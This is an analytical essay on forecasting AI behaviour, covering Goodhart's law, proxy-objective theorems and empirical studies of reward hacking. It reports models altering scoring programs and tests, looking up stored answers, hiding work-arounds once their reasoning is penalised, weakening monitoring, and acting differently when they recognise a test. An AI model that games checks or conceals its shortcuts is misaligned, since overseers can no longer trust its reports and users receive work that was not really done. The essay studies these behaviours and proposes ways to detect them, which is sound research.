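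Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. But Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that models trained against small reward models eventually get worse by the true measure. Kwa and colleagues think the goal and the error are probably not independent.

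In one example, the goal follows a bell curve, and the score is exactly right for any plan more than one standard deviation from the average. For plans nearer the average, the score has errors that average out to zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from plans near the average with large errors, so the search never finds plans much more than one standard deviation better than average. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where errors tend to be larger when the goal is low, a thinner tail makes the result worse. Raising the score threshold tenfold divides the expected goal by 100 for one tail and by 1,000 for a thinner one.

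One response is to search less aggressively when the scores look unreliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the score distribution for each prompt and choose more cautiously when many answers score close to the maximum. They call this a heavy tail, although their scores have an upper limit. Their method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But it relies on the scores of the model's drafts, so it can't measure the errors of answers the model has not drafted.

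### Regularities that end when someone acts on them

So far the search has changed which plan the agent picks, but not the relation between score and quality across all plans. Goodhart's law was originally about cases where the relation itself changes. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The more familiar version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

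The Lucas critique, a closely related argument in economics, explains why such relations may break down. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models fitted to past behaviour can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. For instance, unemployment may have been low in years when inflation was unexpectedly high. If a government tries to exploit this by raising inflation every year, workers and firms will come to expect the inflation and set wages accordingly, and the benefit will disappear. Lucas proposed modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

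An AI system can end a regularity in the same way. Suppose a company finds that 99% of an agent's failed tasks took more than an hour. It starts reviewing every task that long, and penalises the agent in further training for any failure the reviewers find. A forecast that uses the old figure as a constraint predicts that the reviewers will catch 99% of failures. But the agent can now score better by splitting long tasks into 50-minute parts, whether or not it does the work properly. Goodhart's remark is a reason not to rely on the one-hour rule, and Lucas's argument is a reason to ask what the agent gains and what it can change.

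A system can also change people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose taste shifts towards whatever they have already seen. From 100,000 settings, the developers choose the one with the highest predicted satisfaction. They correctly estimate the user's original taste but assume that it counts for as much as 50 past recommendations, when it counts for only 5. Predicted and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across all the settings, but the chosen setting has a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 and a real satisfaction of only 986. The best available setting reaches 56,539.

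Many regularities will survive, because the system can't change them or has nothing to gain by doing so. Wolf's die couldn't change in response to Jaynes's analysis. A forecaster has to check whether an AI system can change a regularity and whether it would gain from changing it. A record of how steady the regularity has been doesn't show either.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how accurate an objective has to be before a very capable system can safely pursue it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses objectives that depend only on outcomes and that developers fix in advance. In its model, a developer supplies a proxy reward, and an agent that knows its environment picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

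They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an arbitrary policy is useless but harmless, like a robot whose untrained controls make it fall over. An agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective is dangerous, because it may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold somewhere between the two. Its first theorem says that to stay above the threshold v, the proxy must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

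(1/p) × D(v‖u)

Here u is slightly more than the average true value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and D(v‖u) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, is p. A low p increases the requirement because the designer has to rank many alternatives in case the best ones are impossible.

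The size of this requirement depends heavily on the inputs. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures: describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might have millions or billions of entries. For D alone to reach one terabyte with v at 0.5, u would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The prohibitive result therefore depends on the assumption that acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare among those an arbitrary objective might favour.

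The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes that have the same value, but it still treats the groups as independent. The paper argues that grouping helps little, but this assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. A broad group such as "the electricity stays on" would probably contain at least one attainable outcome in nearly every environment, which would make p close to 1 and the requirement much smaller.

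I find the paper's account of how harm arises more convincing than its estimate of the number of bits. In its main example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent taking random actions would be very unlikely to do either, so a forecast based on typical behaviour would be accurate for that agent but dangerously wrong for the capable one.

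### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy that, when optimised by some limited amount, does better than an uninformed policy, as long as uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. They model limited optimisation as exponential tilting that starts from the best uninformed policies.

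A little optimisation can help because, as β increases, tilting changes the average true value at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and proxy score. If the two are positively correlated among ordinary policies, the first small increase in β raises the average true value. At higher β, the covariance is measured over the policies that the tilted distribution makes likely. It may be negative there, in which case increasing β further lowers the average true value.

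Suppose 60% of plans achieve nothing and have a score and a true value of 0. Another 39.9% complete the task and have a score and true value of 1. The remaining 0.1% are harmful workarounds with a score of 2 and a true value of −10. The average true value is 0.39 without optimisation (β = 0) and rises to 0.67 at β = 2, but falls to −0.32 at β = 4 and −9.8 at β = 10.

Early stopping and relative-entropy penalties both limit optimisation, but the theorem only proves that a suitable limit exists. In the example, finding that limit requires knowing how common and harmful the work-arounds are. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation on principle.

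The theorems don't cover two important cases, which Marklund and colleagues leave for future work. Developers can revise an objective as they see what a system does, and most deployed models have fixed weights and aren't explicitly maximising anything.

### One wrong value among a million

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an objective can pass a strict accuracy test and still be disastrous. Their optimiser starts from an initial distribution at zero power. As its power increases, the average of its target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability goes to states where the target is close to its maximum. Exponential tilting is one example. They call a proxy catastrophic if every optimiser that targets it, from every initial distribution that gives all states some chance, ends up at the lowest possible human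 value.

In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a single wrong value can make a proxy catastrophic. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People value its four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 leads a powerful optimiser to cause the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so a catastrophic proxy could give the correct value for 99.9999% of them. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those as well as one bad state, which is harder to overlook.

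In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is, because the proxy needs only an arbitrarily narrow spike at the worst state. Another result covers proxies that include everything people care about but trade those things off differently than people do. For example, a restaurant's agent may value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but its best plan could be to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction.

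Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist. They call the spike unnatural and expect most natural proxies to be fine under a strict test. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce, which brings back the dispute over counting goals. The theorems also deal with unlimited optimising power and don't give the amount a particular system would need. Their main use for a forecaster is to show that a high rate of agreement on sampled states can't rule out disaster when a strong optimiser chooses the state.

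### Was the objective simply missing from the list?

Jaynes's followers could reply, as they usually do, that the forecaster left out a constraint. Here the missing constraint is the score the system was pursuing, so entropy maximisation is not at fault.

Much of this is right. The examples above show no mistake in the mathematics, and adding the payment to the list corrects the forecast for the player who earns a pound for every head.

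But the coin game is unusually easy, because everyone can see which arrangement pays the most. The developers of an AI system may have written its scoring program without knowing which output would score highest, and the purpose of the search is to find out. The system may also be pursuing something other than a high score. Maier and colleagues point out that limited data, limited model size and imperfect training all prevent a model from fully satisfying its training objective, so the developers' reward is only an approximate guide to what the model will do.

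Measuring the average score doesn't solve this problem. As with the agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks, the average and its minimax guarantee don't determine how likely a work-around is.

If the forecaster does add an objective, the forecast depends most on the scores they know least about. In the earlier example, 1 of the agent's plans in 1,000 is a work-around. If all ordinary plans have the same score, a work-around scores higher by d, and β is 10, the probability of a work-around is 13% when d is 0.5, 52% when d is 0.7 and 89% when d is 0.9. The forecaster therefore has to know d to within about 0.1, for a kind of plan they may never have seen. A stronger search requires even more accuracy. At β = 100, an error of 0.1 in d multiplies the odds of a work-around by about 22,000.

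The forecaster could average over the possible values of d. If they think there is a 10% chance that d is 0.9 and a 90% chance that it is 0, the forecast is 9%. If they raise the 10% to 30%, the forecast rises to 27%. The result now depends almost entirely on their judgement about whether a high-scoring work-around exists, rather than on counting plans.

Applying maximum entropy to d itself doesn't supply that judgement either. If every value of d from −1 to 1 is equally probable, the forecast is 16%. Widening the range to −2 to 2 raises the forecast to 33%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the system.

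## What AI systems that search have done

The behaviour of past systems can help a forecaster judge whether a high-scoring work-around exists and whether a system will find it. Some of the evidence comes from researchers who expected one behaviour and got another. Since 2025, researchers have also counted how often language models use work-arounds, which they usually call reward hacking or cheating. In several cases we can compare the count with the rate a baseline forecast would have given.

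### Four limits that people assumed

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people working on them. Some of the surprises were welcome. In 2016 DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo faced Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go players learn to play a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, though the rules allow it on any line. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The part of AlphaGo that imitated human players gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and human players now accept shoulder hits on the fifth line.

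In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers trained an agent to get a high score and assumed that this would mean finishing the race. The score counts targets hit along the course, and a boat can hit the same ones any number of times. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, repeatedly catching fire, and scored about 20% more on average than human players. Nobody can score as much by completing the course normally. If a forecaster had taken normal races as the reference distribution and the agent's average score as a constraint, no distribution over those races would have satisfied that constraint.

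Another group trained a robot claw to grasp objects by asking people to compare video clips of its attempts. The researchers assumed that these people could see whether the claw was holding the object, but the single camera angle made it hard to tell how far away the claw was. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. Counting only the positions that look like a grasp would have given a forecaster a useful warning. If the claw can be anywhere along a 50 cm line of sight and only 1 cm of it allows a real grasp, 98% of the positions that look right are wrong. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

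In the last case, an algorithm searched for ways to move a simulated two-legged robot. Trials normally end when the robot's torso drops too low, but researchers removed that rule to see what else the algorithm would find. They sorted the movements by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that zero was impossible. The robot fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, and its feet hardly ever touched the ground. A forecaster who shared the researchers' assumption would have given this zero probability and received an infinite log loss.

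Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising. Nobody counted the systems that behaved as expected, so the collection can't show how often surprises occur. However, it mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model would misbehave, so most of the surprises came up during research on something else.

### One model on two sets of tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on two sets of software and AI research tasks. o3 tried a work-around in 0.7% of runs on the first set, HCAST. Work-arounds were more than 43 times as common on the second, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried one in every run. o3's work-arounds included altering the scoring program and finding an answer that the program had stored for checking.

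A forecaster who used the HCAST rate as a constraint would have expected about one work-around in 150 runs of RE-Bench, but the real number would have been at least 45. METR suggests several reasons for the difference. In RE-Bench, the model can read the whole scoring program, which makes the program easier to bypass and may also make the model more likely to think of bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR connected the model to different software for the two benchmarks.

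The true rates may be higher still. METR looked for work-arounds by reading unusually high-scoring runs and by having another model flag suspicious ones. When it tried both methods on the same runs of a different model, each missed work-arounds that the other had found.

METR also ran one task 20 times with each of four added instructions and counted how often o3's first response included a plan for a workaround. Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

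| Added instruction | Runs with a planned work-around |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To keep to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to engage in reward hacking | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each row has only 20 runs, so chance could explain the differences. The results still show that an instruction not to cheat is a poor substitute for an enforced constraint.

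Human behaviour would have been a poor reference distribution for o3. METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, offering more money for higher scores, but knows of only one who used a work-around like o3's. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally saw them do so.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made work-arounds easier to count. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs in large software projects. They changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification implies an answer of 2, the changed test might require 3. In their main experiments, they told models to follow the specification, to stop if a test was wrong,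 and not to modify the tests. A model could therefore pass only by a work-around.

When Zhong and colleagues changed one expected answer per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. The odds of a work-around were about 100 times as high on SWE-bench, although the model and the type of contradiction were the same. A forecaster who treated the instructions as enforced constraints would have predicted a pass rate of zero on both.

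Zhong and colleagues also measured what changes the rate. The results below come from tasks with two tests that contradict each other.

| Change | Model and collection | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Looser instructions instead of strict | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 66% |
| Several submissions, with feedback on failed tests | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |
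| Option to stop and alert a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and alert a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

The 92% rate somewhat overstates the problem, because the loosest instructions required the model to follow the specification and pass every test, and it could not do both. But without the requirement to pass every test, the rate was still above 85%.

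Giving GPT-5 the option to stop cut its rate of work-arounds by five-sixths, though adding one permitted action hardly changes a count of everything a model could do. We would expect this from a system that compares its options and now has a better one. It may also explain why these instructions worked better than METR's, which mostly told o3 what not to do. The strictest instructions here also told the model to stop and point out the faulty test. Even under those instructions, o3 used work-arounds on 33% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, and the option to stop reduced work-arounds much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

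### Two models from the same pretraining

Real tasks usually have an honest solution. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on such tasks, including cleaning data and using a system's logs to find the cause of a fault. Thaman planted no weaknesses and, as is common in public tests, left some of the material used to check the work where the model could read it. Models used a work-around in 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% of runs (DeepSeek-R1-Zero).

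DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero allow a direct comparison with a maximum-entropy forecast because they share the same design and pretraining. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used work-arounds in 0.6% of runs and solved 77.8% of tasks, while R1-Zero solved 81.2%. A forecaster could take V3's behaviour as the reference distribution and tilt it to match R1-Zero's success rate, with no other constraint. Even if all of V3's work-arounds came in successful runs, this would multiply their rate by only 0.812/0.778, or 1.04, for a forecast of 0.63%. R1-Zero's measured rate was 22 times that forecast.

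The 95% confidence interval for V3 runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, so even a forecast of 2.6% would be far too low. However, the two models differ in all of their training after pretraining, and Thaman doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparisons within other companies show differences in the same direction. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, and its reasoning model o3 had 11.8%.

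Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities for work-arounds but a typical honest solution of 23 steps instead of 12. A forecast that counts the available work-arounds would not change, but the measured rate of work-arounds rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0.6% to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across models is clear. A forecaster should therefore expect a low rate on easy tasks to rise on harder ones.

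When Thaman enforced limits that had only been assumed, by protecting the checking material and verifying each step, the average rate of work-arounds fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the work-arounds had done little to help the models solve the tasks.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change whether a model mentions its work-arounds. To estimate this effect for its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google analysed an existing training run that applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

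During training, words associated with work-arounds became 61% less frequent, but the features of solutions that tend to accompany work-arounds became 26% more common. The share of work-arounds that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A forecaster might estimate the number of work-arounds from the model's reasoning and assume that the silent share will stay at 11.2%. For every 100 work-arounds at the start, a 61% fall in mentions would lead the forecaster to estimate 39 at the end, about 4 of them silent. If the number actually rose by 26%, as the solutions suggest, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent.

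The model could still choose its words freely, so training could reduce the penalty without reducing work-arounds. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned work-arounds about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, though two small runs are not enough to predict the size of the effect in another model. METR had warned in 2025 that punishing the work-arounds a monitor detects could teach models to use subtler ones.

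### Newer models and ordinary use

Most of these rates are for models from 2025 or earlier. Rogero, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has collected more recent ones. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried work-arounds in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. In June, Cursor, which makes programming tools, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro. According to the review, in 63% of the successful attempts Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

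Studies disagree on whether more capable models use work-arounds more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found this pattern in every model family except OpenAI's GPT. Zhong and colleagues found it in every family except Claude, and *SpecBench* found the opposite. The trend may also be changing. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

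Misbehaviour seems much less common in ordinary use than in the most tempting tests. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that both were common, but severe cases occurred in only about 2% of sessions.

An agent may use work-arounds rarely in ordinary use but often on benchmarks. Suppose 1 in 100 of a company's tasks has tests that contradict its specification, and an agent uses a work-around on 54% of those tasks and never on the others. Its overall rate is 0.54%. That figure is a good forecast for the company's usual mix of tasks, but 100 times too low for the tasks with faulty tests. Benchmarks such as *ImpossibleBench* provide the 54% figure, but the company has to measure how often its own tasks have faulty tests.

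Developers can also miss such behaviour before releasing a model. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests that target this behaviour, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

### Mistakes, imitation and habit

A work-around doesn't prove that a model searched for it, and some of METR's cases may be simple mistakes. On one task, o3 often tried to read the answers from a file, although nobody had given it any answers. METR counted these runs as work-arounds because training might have taught o3 to look, but said it isn't clear whether this is cheating. On another task, models often used operations that the instructions prohibited. METR didn't count these runs because the models might have forgotten the rule.

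Mistakes can't explain the results of *ImpossibleBench*. To pass by accident, a program would have to be wrong in exactly the way the altered test requires and still pass all the other tests. That could happen occasionally, but not in 76% of tasks. Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation, since a model might treat the tests as showing what the user really wants. But when METR asked o3 10 times whether one of its planned work-arounds was what the user intended, the answer was no every time, though on some other tasks it was consistently yes.

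Imitation is harder to rule out, because people write about gaming tests and language models learn from what people write. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning, but it warned against extending this to other families of models. Imitation alone doesn't explain the difference between the two DeepSeek models, since both had the same pretraining and the one that learned mainly from examples rarely used work-arounds.

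The search can also take place outside the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that improved its own instructions by keeping changes that scored well with an AI judge. One change raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more accurate at identifying defects. Keeping the high-scoring changes was enough to exploit the judge's weakness, without any part of the system needing to understand it.

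Training can search in the same way and leave the model with a habit. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so a work-around there is evidence of what they learned earlier. If the habit is fixed, logs of the model's behaviour on similar tasks should predict it fairly well. Logs are less useful for a model that compares the available routes each time, because a new task may offer a work-around it has never used.

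Some evidence suggests that models compare routes. In 72% of the work-arounds that Thaman found in models with visible reasoning, the model wrote a justification, often that the shortcut would save time. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, but models' behaviour also suggests that they compare routes. Rogero reports that when developers block one way of finding the answers to a test, agents often look for another. A narrow habit would stop working once developers blocked its usual route.

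## Detecting search and adjusting the forecast

A forecaster can block an agent's usual route to find out whether the agent compares routes. An agent that acts from habit should switch to its other routes roughly in proportion to how often it took them before, while one that searches for a high score should switch to the best-scoring route left, even if it almost never took that route before.

### Closing the honest route

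The company with the programming agent could try this on the new version, which passes the tests on 80% of ordinary tasks. Suppose it gives the agent tasks that can't be finished properly because one of the tests contradicts the specification, but leaves the test file editable. The simplest maximum-entropy forecast removes proper work from the old version's logs and divides the other three probabilities by 0.40, which keeps their proportions.

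| Outcome | Old logs | Route closed, same proportions | Route closed, 80% still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes properly | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives up | 30% | 75% | 15.4% |
| Asks for help | 9% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Uses a work-around | 1% | 2.5% | 80% |

Only a work-around can pass these tests, so an agent that still passes 80% of the time must use one 80% of the time. The proportional forecast predicts a work-around in only 2.5% of runs, so a few runs can distinguish the two forecasts. In 20 runs, the proportional forecast gives a 91% chance of at most one work-around, while an agent that keeps up its success rate will use about 16. Starting from the forecast for the new version instead of the old logs raises the 2.5% to 6.2%, which is still far below 80%.

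The test has a basis in earlier theory. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on work by Kenton and colleagues (2023), who defined an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. A thermostat arguably meets that definition, because if someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer and keeps the room at the same temperature. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* argues that a steady result from varying actions reveals a control system, even when nobody can see inside it.

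A high rate of work-arounds is therefore evidence that the agent steers towards passing the tests, but not that it drafts and compares plans. The difference matters on new tasks because a planner may find a route that nobody listed, whereas a thermostat, which steers without planning, can only switch the heating on or off.

The contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* also left no honest way to pass, and GPT-5's rate of workarounds differed greatly between the two sets of tasks. A company should therefore run the test on the kind of task it wants to forecast.

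### False alarms

Work-arounds can become common without any search. Suppose an agent first decides whether to persist with a task, and persists 61% of the time. While persisting, it has a fixed habit of editing the tests after its program has failed ten times, though programs rarely fail that often on ordinary tasks. When the task can't be solved honestly, every program fails, so the agent edits the tests in 61% of runs without comparing alternatives. The proportional forecast misses this because it treats proper work and work-arounds as separate options, whereas this agent chooses only whether to persist, and persisting can lead to either.

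The company can check for such a habit by changing the reward for a work-around while keeping the rest of the task the same. For example, it can tell the agent that the grader uses its own protected copy of the tests. A searching agent that believes this has no reason to edit the visible copy, but an agent with the habit will probably edit it anyway.

An agent may also respond to something that looks useful but isn't. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move step by step through small grids to a goal square. The model fetched the key in every run where a locked door blocked the way. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key.

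An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that training had led it to associate keys with progress in games. In another experiment, they isolated the key's effect by comparing grids that were identical except for a useless key on one of two equally short paths. A company could similarly compare tasks that mention the test file equally prominently but differ in whether they have an honest solution.

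### Tests that the system recognises

A system can also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues list this as one weakness of judging goals from behaviour, because a system with harmful goals may act well in a safety test when doing so serves those goals.

If the programming agent recognises half the closed-route tests and uses no work-arounds in them, its work-around rate falls from 80% to 40%, still 16 times the proportional forecast. It would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring the rate down to the forecast 2.5%. A capable model might do that, because a test that contradicts its own specification is a rather obvious trap. The company can make recognition less likely by using tasks from its deployment logs, which probably include some where a faulty test or a broken service closed the honest route by accident.

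Recognition can also raise the rate. A model that thinks everything is simulated, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, may cheat more freely than it would in deployment.

A low rate can also have innocent explanations, such as the agent failing to find the work-around or judging that asking for help was the better option. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues separated ability from inclination by measuring what language models can do and then how fully they use those abilities towards a goal. The company could make a similar distinction by repeating its test with a work-around that the agent can hardly miss.

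### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that doesn't require changing the task. It draws on Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MEG is how much better we predict a system's behaviour when we assume it pursues a given goal than when we assume it chooses at random.

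To calculate it, we need to know what pursuing the goal would look like. Agents differ in skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that an agent could achieve, and for each one take the policy with the highest causal entropy. In the Markov decision processes they study, these are the exponential policies described earlier, and β sets how closely a policy sticks to the goal. MEG is the highest value that any β gives to

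average of Σ [ln P(action | state) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

where P is the exponential policy and the average is over what the system really does.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese on its left or right, and can tell which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, the exponential policy moves towards the cheese with probability

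e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

This equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, the highest possible for one choice between two moves.

We can read these scores as evidence. If the first mouse pursues cheese with that degree of skill, its behaviour over ten typical trials is about 7 times as probable as it would be if the mouse moved at random. Over 24 trials, it is about 100 times as probable. Longer tasks can provide more evidence and so allow higher scores, which makes it hard to compare MEG across tasks of different sizes.

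Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, because halving β compensates. MEG is zero for anything the system can't influence. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time.

For the programming agent, MEG towards passing the tests can't replace the closed-route test. When the honest route is open, two of the four outcomes pass, and an agent that passes 80% of the time scores 0.19, like the mouse, whether it works honestly or edits the tests. When the route is closed, the agent that still passes 80% of the time scores 0.46, but the agent that uses work-arounds only 2.5% of the time also scores 0.31. It gets this score because it fails more consistently than an agent choosing at random among the three outcomes.

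Random choice is a poor baseline for an agent with strong habits. If we replace it with the proportions from the old logs, the scores become 2.46 nats for the agent that keeps passing and zero for the one that follows the logs.

### Experiments in a small grid

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square towards the cliff.

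*Measuring Goal-Directedness* reports an experiment that mixed random moves into the best policy. MEG towards the environment's reward was 2.4 nats with 10% random moves, 0.20 nats with 50%, and almost zero with 90%. Another experiment used optimal agents and widened the goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG towards the true reward | MEG towards the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
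| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies reach a goal that covers more squares, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. MEG towards the true reward therefore fell by about half as the goal grew, despite a small rise between three squares and four.

The last column comes from a version of MEG for cases where the goal is unknown. An algorithm tries many utility functions, represented by a small neural network, and keeps the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. These scores stayed high because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, just as an agent that wanted only those would. A forecaster who took the fitted goal literally would wrongly expect the agent to ignore the other squares even when something blocked the nearest ones.

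The noisy agents show the same problem more clearly. With 10% random moves, the fitted goal scored 26.1 nats, about eleven times as much as the reward the researchers had used to build the policy, so the goal that fits best need not be the one that produced the behaviour. The algorithm can also miss the best fit, so its score is only a lower bound on the best possible score. For a goal of one square, it found a score of 34.3, but the true reward scores 37.8.

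The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has the highest possible MEG towards its own actions, so we would learn little by measuring a language model against the text it writes. If the agent cares about something the researcher left out, its MEG may be misleadingly low.

If an agent can affect a distant target only through certain nearer variables, its MEG towards those variables is at least as high as its MEG towards the target. This theorem makes it easier to choose which variables to measure, because an agent with aims for next week must also show evidence of goal-directedness in how it affects tomorrow.

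Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could distinguish an agent's true goals from goals that happen to fit its behaviour. This would combine MEG with something like the closed-route test.

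### Goals and the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes only the fit between a system and the model someone chose for it. The mouse might want cheese, that particular piece of cheese or just an end to its hunger, and the same trips through the grid support all three goals.

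They also object that the model assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Calculating what each mouse thinks the other is thinking soon becomes impractical.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, and they acknowledge that the result may be due to the type of classifier they used.

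*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that with a measure like MEG, the researcher states the candidate goals openly and the score is relative to them. I think this is usually enough for forecasting, because a company doesn't need to know its agent's actual goal if every goal that fits the logs leads to the same prediction.

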